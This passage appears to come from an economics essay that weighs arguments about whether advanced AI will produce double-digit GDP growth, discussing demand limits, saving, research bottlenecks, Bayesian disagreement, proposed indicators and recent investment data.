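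Consumer spending raises a separate difficulty. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs as things people may keep paying for after AI has made everything else cheap. GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in each kind of output, weighted by what people spend on it. Suppose automated goods and services grow by 18% a year and the rest by 2%:

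| Share of spending on automated output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 35% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 5.2% |

The technology is the same in these rows. If falling prices cut the automated share from a half to a fifth, growth drops from double digits to close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

Coey's answer to weak links, that inventors can aim at whatever has become scarce and expensive, also applies here. It works for messy jobs and perhaps for scarce materials, but not for a good that people want because a person provides it. Erdil and Besiroglu had guessed that such preferences cover 5 to 10% of tasks, but the share of *spending* could grow far beyond that as other prices fell. The economist Diane Coyle makes a related complaint in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). She writes that almost all studies of AI and growth examine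 how much more the economy could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for.

The worry about buyers concerns their income, not their tastes. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers what happens if AI automates most work and wages collapse as a share of income. Firms that expect weak sales may stop investing, and output could fall even though the economy could produce more than ever. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes a slower version in a Bank for International Settlements paper, *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, so the consumer market that rewards AI innovation may shrink.

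Growth can continue as long as the owners of machines keep investing, as in Davidson's exchange with Vollrath over leisure. Consumer spending also need not fall when its share of output does. If investment rose from 20% to 60% of output, consumer spending would drop from 80% to 40% of output, but it would return to its original level once output had doubled. The objection is strongest early on, when wages have fallen and output has not yet grown enough to compensate.

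EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, in which growth takes one of these two values depending on how saving responds to automation. Growth of 11.7% would prove Moll and Imas wrong, while 2.2% is ordinary. Takeoff modelers have mostly fixed the saving rate or, as in GATE, let an ideal planner choose it, and neither approach tests whether real households and firms would save enough.

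The condition on cyber incidents looks like the least demanding of the five. To turn a year of 15% growth into one of 10%, attacks would have to reduce that year's output by more than 4%. GDP measures production, so destroying savings or data lowers it only to the extent that production stops, and repairs count as output. A severe attack could still do lasting damage by making firms afraid to hand their systems over to AI, but that belongs with the reasons to expect slow automation.

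That leaves research, where effort would have to grow by 24% a year to keep technology advancing at 8% a year, at the ratio of one third used earlier. Only AIs doing research could supply that growth. A result in mathematics is only partial evidence that they could, because researchers in other fields have to wait for experiments. In November, Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) referred back to a September guest post in which Ramez Naam argued that no runaway loop of AI improving AI is imminent.

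Double-digit growth may not need this condition, though. GATE produces growth above 20% without it, so fast enough automation can substitute for faster science, at least for some years.

How much the list should lower anyone's estimate depends on how correlated the conditions are. If five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold 33% of the time. With a 60% chance each, all five would hold only 8% of the time. But capable robots would help meet several of the conditions at once, because they would speed up automation, shrink the range of goods that only people can make, and run experiments. Saving and human relationships depend much less on what AI can do, so they are probably more independent obstacles.

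### Why the arguments fail to persuade

Moll and Imas think people at AI companies extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy, and that motivated reasoning and the elegance of growth theory also have some influence. Three weeks earlier, Clancy had offered an explanation in Asterisk Magazine that applies to both sides. He wrote that he and his opponents are still exchanging the arguments they used in 2023, which are too weak to have changed either side's mind. In his view, people's beliefs come mostly from a lifetime of evidence about how the world changes, almost none of it about AI.

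Clancy concedes that this claim is close to a tautology if a weak argument just means one that fails to persuade. He supports it independently by examining the arguments themselves. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, produce explosive growth only under some assumptions, and a reader who already doubted those assumptions has no reason to stop doubting them.

Probability theory adds a twist. Take one person who starts at 2.5% and another who starts at 25%, roughly where the two groups in the 2022 tournament ended. Both see the same evidence and agree on how much likelier it would be if explosive growth were coming:

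| How much likelier the evidence is if explosive growth is coming | Skeptic | Believer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| 2 times | 4.9% | 40% | 35 points |
| 10 times | 20% | 77% | 57 points |
| 100 times | 72% | 97% | 25 points |

Fairly strong evidence widens the gap between these two people in percentage points, even though both are reasoning correctly and updating their estimates in the same direction. Only overwhelming evidence narrows it again. A persistent gap therefore doesn't prove that either side is being stubborn.

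Clancy's account fits the debate over growth better than the debate over AI's capabilities. Acemoglu and the superforecasters have both raised their estimates of what AI can do because they could watch it improve, but nobody has yet seen AI transform an economy.

### Tests that the data could settle

In May, Anton Shenk had proposed waiting for that evidence and deciding beforehand what to look for. Writing for AI Frontiers, he argued that forecasts differ because people disagree about whether AI's failures at some tasks are temporary, whether institutions will keep firms from using AI, and whether AI can automate innovation.

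Shenk would watch wages to judge the limits of AI. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople remain valuable, Acemoglu is right that hard tasks resist automation. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is taking over the hard tasks too. Wages may show which tasks AI can do, but they are a poor guide to how fast the economy will grow, because the first pattern can also accompany very fast growth. In the extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP grows by 15% while pay falls in cognitive occupations and rises steeply in the others.

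His test for institutions is more relevant to the disagreement. He would track whether AI use keeps spreading in regulated, labor-intensive sectors such as health care, or levels off where licensing and liability apply. Moll and Imas expect AI to progress rapidly while the economy changes slowly, so rapid adoption in hospitals would count against their view, but better AI systems alone would not.

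Shenk lists three measures of innovation: patents per dollar of research, the time from starting a project to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. The decisive sign would be research output that grows with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers. Several of these measures change slowly; for example, a drug that AI designed in 2026 may not finish its trials before Moll's bet ends.

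In May, Shenk judged that the skeptics were "winning on points". Fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors were using AI, according to the Census Bureau, and neither wages nor scientific productivity had shifted. He added that this was weak evidence about forecasts for the 2030s.

### Investment first, productivity later

By November, AI was clearly visible in the American economy, mainly as spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without data center construction. He found that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, since the United States imports most of the equipment. He estimated that construction and the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, had together raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. Both GDP figures are changes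 in the level of GDP, and Furman warns that the gains would reverse if the boom ended.

His estimate leaves out any gain in productivity. He believes a small gain has begun, but writes that it is hard to see and that the signs are debatable. At the end of the month, Wolfers (2026) was "still waiting for AI’s productivity boom" in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*. So far AI has added more to demand than to supply, the opposite of the shortage of buyers that Imas describes, though wages have not collapsed either.

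The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that official GDP figures can exaggerate AI's contribution because they immediately include the huge spending on data centers. The figures can also understate AI's wider effect, because companies often book the cost of training models as a running expense rather than an investment, and the benefits to other firms are hard to trace.

Investment can also be evidence of what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backward from AI spending to the growth that would justify it. They get 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth in total by 2030, or about 1 to 12 points a year over four years. Their expected long-run growth rate is about 7%, with substantial risk around it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cautions that such estimates need strong assumptions about market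 power, the chance of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly.

An expected growth rate of 7% can be compatible with Moll and Imas's position because it is an average over very different futures. For example, an 80% chance of 4.5% growth and a 20% chance of 17% growth average 7%. An investor could hold that view, spend accordingly, and still agree with Moll that the boom will probably not happen.

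Forecasts for the next few years are closer together. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3 to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession. That would be strong by recent standards, and at first it would look much like the start of a boom. If growth per person rose smoothly from 2% in 2026 to the 15% that MacAskill needs in 2033, it would be only 3.6% in 2028 and 6.3% in 2030.
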